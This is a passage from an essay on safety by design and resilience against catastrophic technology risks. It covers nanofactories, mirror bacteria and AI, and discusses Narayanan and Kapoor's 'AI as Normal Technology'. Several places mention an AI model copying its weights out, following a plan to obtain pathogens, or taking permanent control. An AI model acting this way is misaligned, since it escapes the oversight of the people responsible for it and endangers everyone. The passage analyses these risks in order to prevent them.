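A safe design gives less protection than a physical law, because another engineer can choose a different design. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes two ways to keep a replicator under control. In a "broadcast architecture", the machines receive their instructions from outside and do not store a plan of themselves. In a "vitamin architecture", they need an ingredient that people have to supply. According to the book, such measures remove almost any possibility of copying outside a highly artificial setting. But they work only if the builder includes them. For nanofactories, the safe design is also simpler and more efficient, so most builders would choose it anyway. AI developers have less reason to choose the safe option, because agents can be worth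 more than services that need constant supervision.

Even a small reduction in risk can be very valuable. In a world of eight billion people, lowering the risk of extinction by half a percentage point prevents 40 million expected deaths. If engineers can do that by choosing a factory they would prefer anyway, they should, even though most of the danger from nanotechnology remains.

Governments and companies can also use safeguards that reduce several risks at once. Screening DNA orders makes it harder for terrorists to obtain a pathogen and would obstruct an AI system following Yudkowsky's plan. Strong security around a model's weights makes it harder for thieves to steal them and for the model to copy itself out. In the nanotechnology example, a safeguard that reduced the risks from weapons and accidents by only a tenth each would lower the total to 1 − 0.955 × 0.9955, or about 4.9%, slightly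 below the 5% that would remain after preventing every accident.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it, as the main approach to catastrophic risks. One of their examples is phishing, the use of fake emails to steal passwords. A model asked to write a persuasive email often cannot tell whether the sender is a marketer or a criminal, so they want most of the defence to come after the email is written. Email filters, for instance, work whether the writer was a person or an AI system. They also argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

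Resilience is a good answer to the problem of substitution, up to a point. Backups help a hospital recover from an attack whether a criminal gang, a careless researcher or a runaway AI agent caused it, and nobody has to predict how the attack will happen. But people can recover only if enough of them survive, their institutions still work, and the attacker stops. Resilience therefore helps much more with a week-long blackout than with an AI system that has taken permanent control.

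Building resilience also takes time, and Narayanan expects there to be plenty. In slides based on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, he predicts that AI will transform society "over decades" and describes preparations for catastrophic risks as "on track". If AI advances faster than that, defenders may not be ready. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* rejects his view of AI but says his policy conclusions may be right for almost the opposite reason. It argues that because AI is so unusual, it is too risky for defenders to slow down while attackers speed up.

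The slides recommend promoting both resilience and wider use of AI. Wider use would give more people defensive tools, but it would also make institutions less dependent on people, which is how gradual disempowerment begins. A society could become better at surviving AI accidents while its members lost influence over how it is run.

### When preventing an accident is enough

Preventing an accident makes a technology safe only if the accident was the main way it could cause a catastrophe, and if the prevention lasts. Prevention is most likely to last if it does not depend on everybody's cooperation and if nobody has the motive and ability to get around it. The cases differ a good deal:

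| What people prevent | Serious dangers that remain | What could undo the prevention |
|---|---|---|
| A collider destroying the Earth | None known | An error in the physicists' arguments |
| A bomb igniting the atmosphere | Nuclear war and fallout | An error in the physicists' arguments |
| Runaway replication, by building only nanofactories | Weapons and arms races | Somebody who builds a replicator deliberately |
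| The escape of mirror bacteria, by never making any | None from mirror bacteria | Any group that makes them anyway |
| An AI agent taking control, by building only limited services | Misuse and gradual disempowerment | Developers who build agents, or services that start to behave like agents |

Mirror bacteria are an unusual case because an accident and an attack would both require the same organism, so if nobody makes it, neither can happen. By contrast, a nanofactory that is safe from accidents can still produce weapons.

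The closest equivalent for AI would be for developers not to build any system that could permanently escape human control. This would prevent the accident and keep such systems from people who might misuse them. It would not prevent the harms that weaker systems can cause by changing incentives, and the protection would last only as long as every company and government able to build such a system chose not to.
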